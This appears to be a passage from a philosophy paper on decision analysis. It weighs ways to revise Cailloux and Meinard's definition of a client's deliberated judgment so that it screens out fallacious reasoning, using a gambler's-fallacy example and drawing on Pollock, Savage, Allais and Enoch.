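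One way Cailloux and Meinard could relax the ban is to admit only arguments with true premises. This partly resembles Pollock's notion of objective justification. According to the Gifford Archives' *Appendix*, a person is objectively justified in a belief if they have an argument for it that is ultimately undefeated relative to the set of all truths. Requiring true premises would exclude a false rumour that the hospital hides its failures, but it wouldn't help the gambler, whose premise that the wheel landed on black ten times is true. The analyst would also have to decide which disputed premises are true, and there may be no agreed way to do that for premises about values.

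Another possibility is to fix the rules of inference, as Pollock does for warrant. The rules of probability would then defeat the argument from the streak whatever the gambler thought. The drawback depends on which other rules are included. Many decision theorists would include the independence axiom, and the analyst would then have to overrule a client who had heard Savage's argument and still preferred Allais's pattern of choices. This is the normative approach that Cailloux and Meinard wanted to avoid. A list containing only deductive logic would be less controversial but would exclude few fallacies. Prakken and Horty quote Pollock's view that all interesting reasoning outside mathematics includes steps that further information can defeat, and deductive logic alone doesn't show which of those steps are bad.

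An analyst could instead use the client's own general standards. Asked about roulette wheels in general, the gambler might agree that they have no memory, and the analyst could then discount reactions that conflict with this principle. But this approach would bring back the adjustment between principles and particular judgments that the definition left out, and someone would have to decide which should give way. The gambler might prefer to abandon the principle and say that wheels do have memories after all. In Beisbart and colleagues' model, whether the agent does so depends partly on weights that someone has to choose. Even requiring only coherence would impose a norm that the client hadn't necessarily accepted.

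The analyst might also exclude some perspectives, such as those in which the client is drunk, panicking or has misread an argument. Clients would often welcome this, and the rules they can agree to before an interview already do some of it. But these exclusions wouldn't cover the stubborn gambler, who is sober. To exclude every perspective in which the client reasons badly, the analyst would need a standard of good reasoning, which would in effect lift the ban. Enoch's question would also apply, because the most natural reason to prefer good reasoning is that it leads to correct answers.

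The simplest solution may be to keep the definition and let the analyst disagree with the result. The analyst can tell the gambler that no argument would change their mind about the streak, but that they are still mistaken. This separates the description of the gambler's judgment from the analyst's opinion of it. It also requires giving up the assumption that an analyst should always base advice on the client's deliberated judgment, since an analyst who knows the odds has good reason not to recommend a bet on red.
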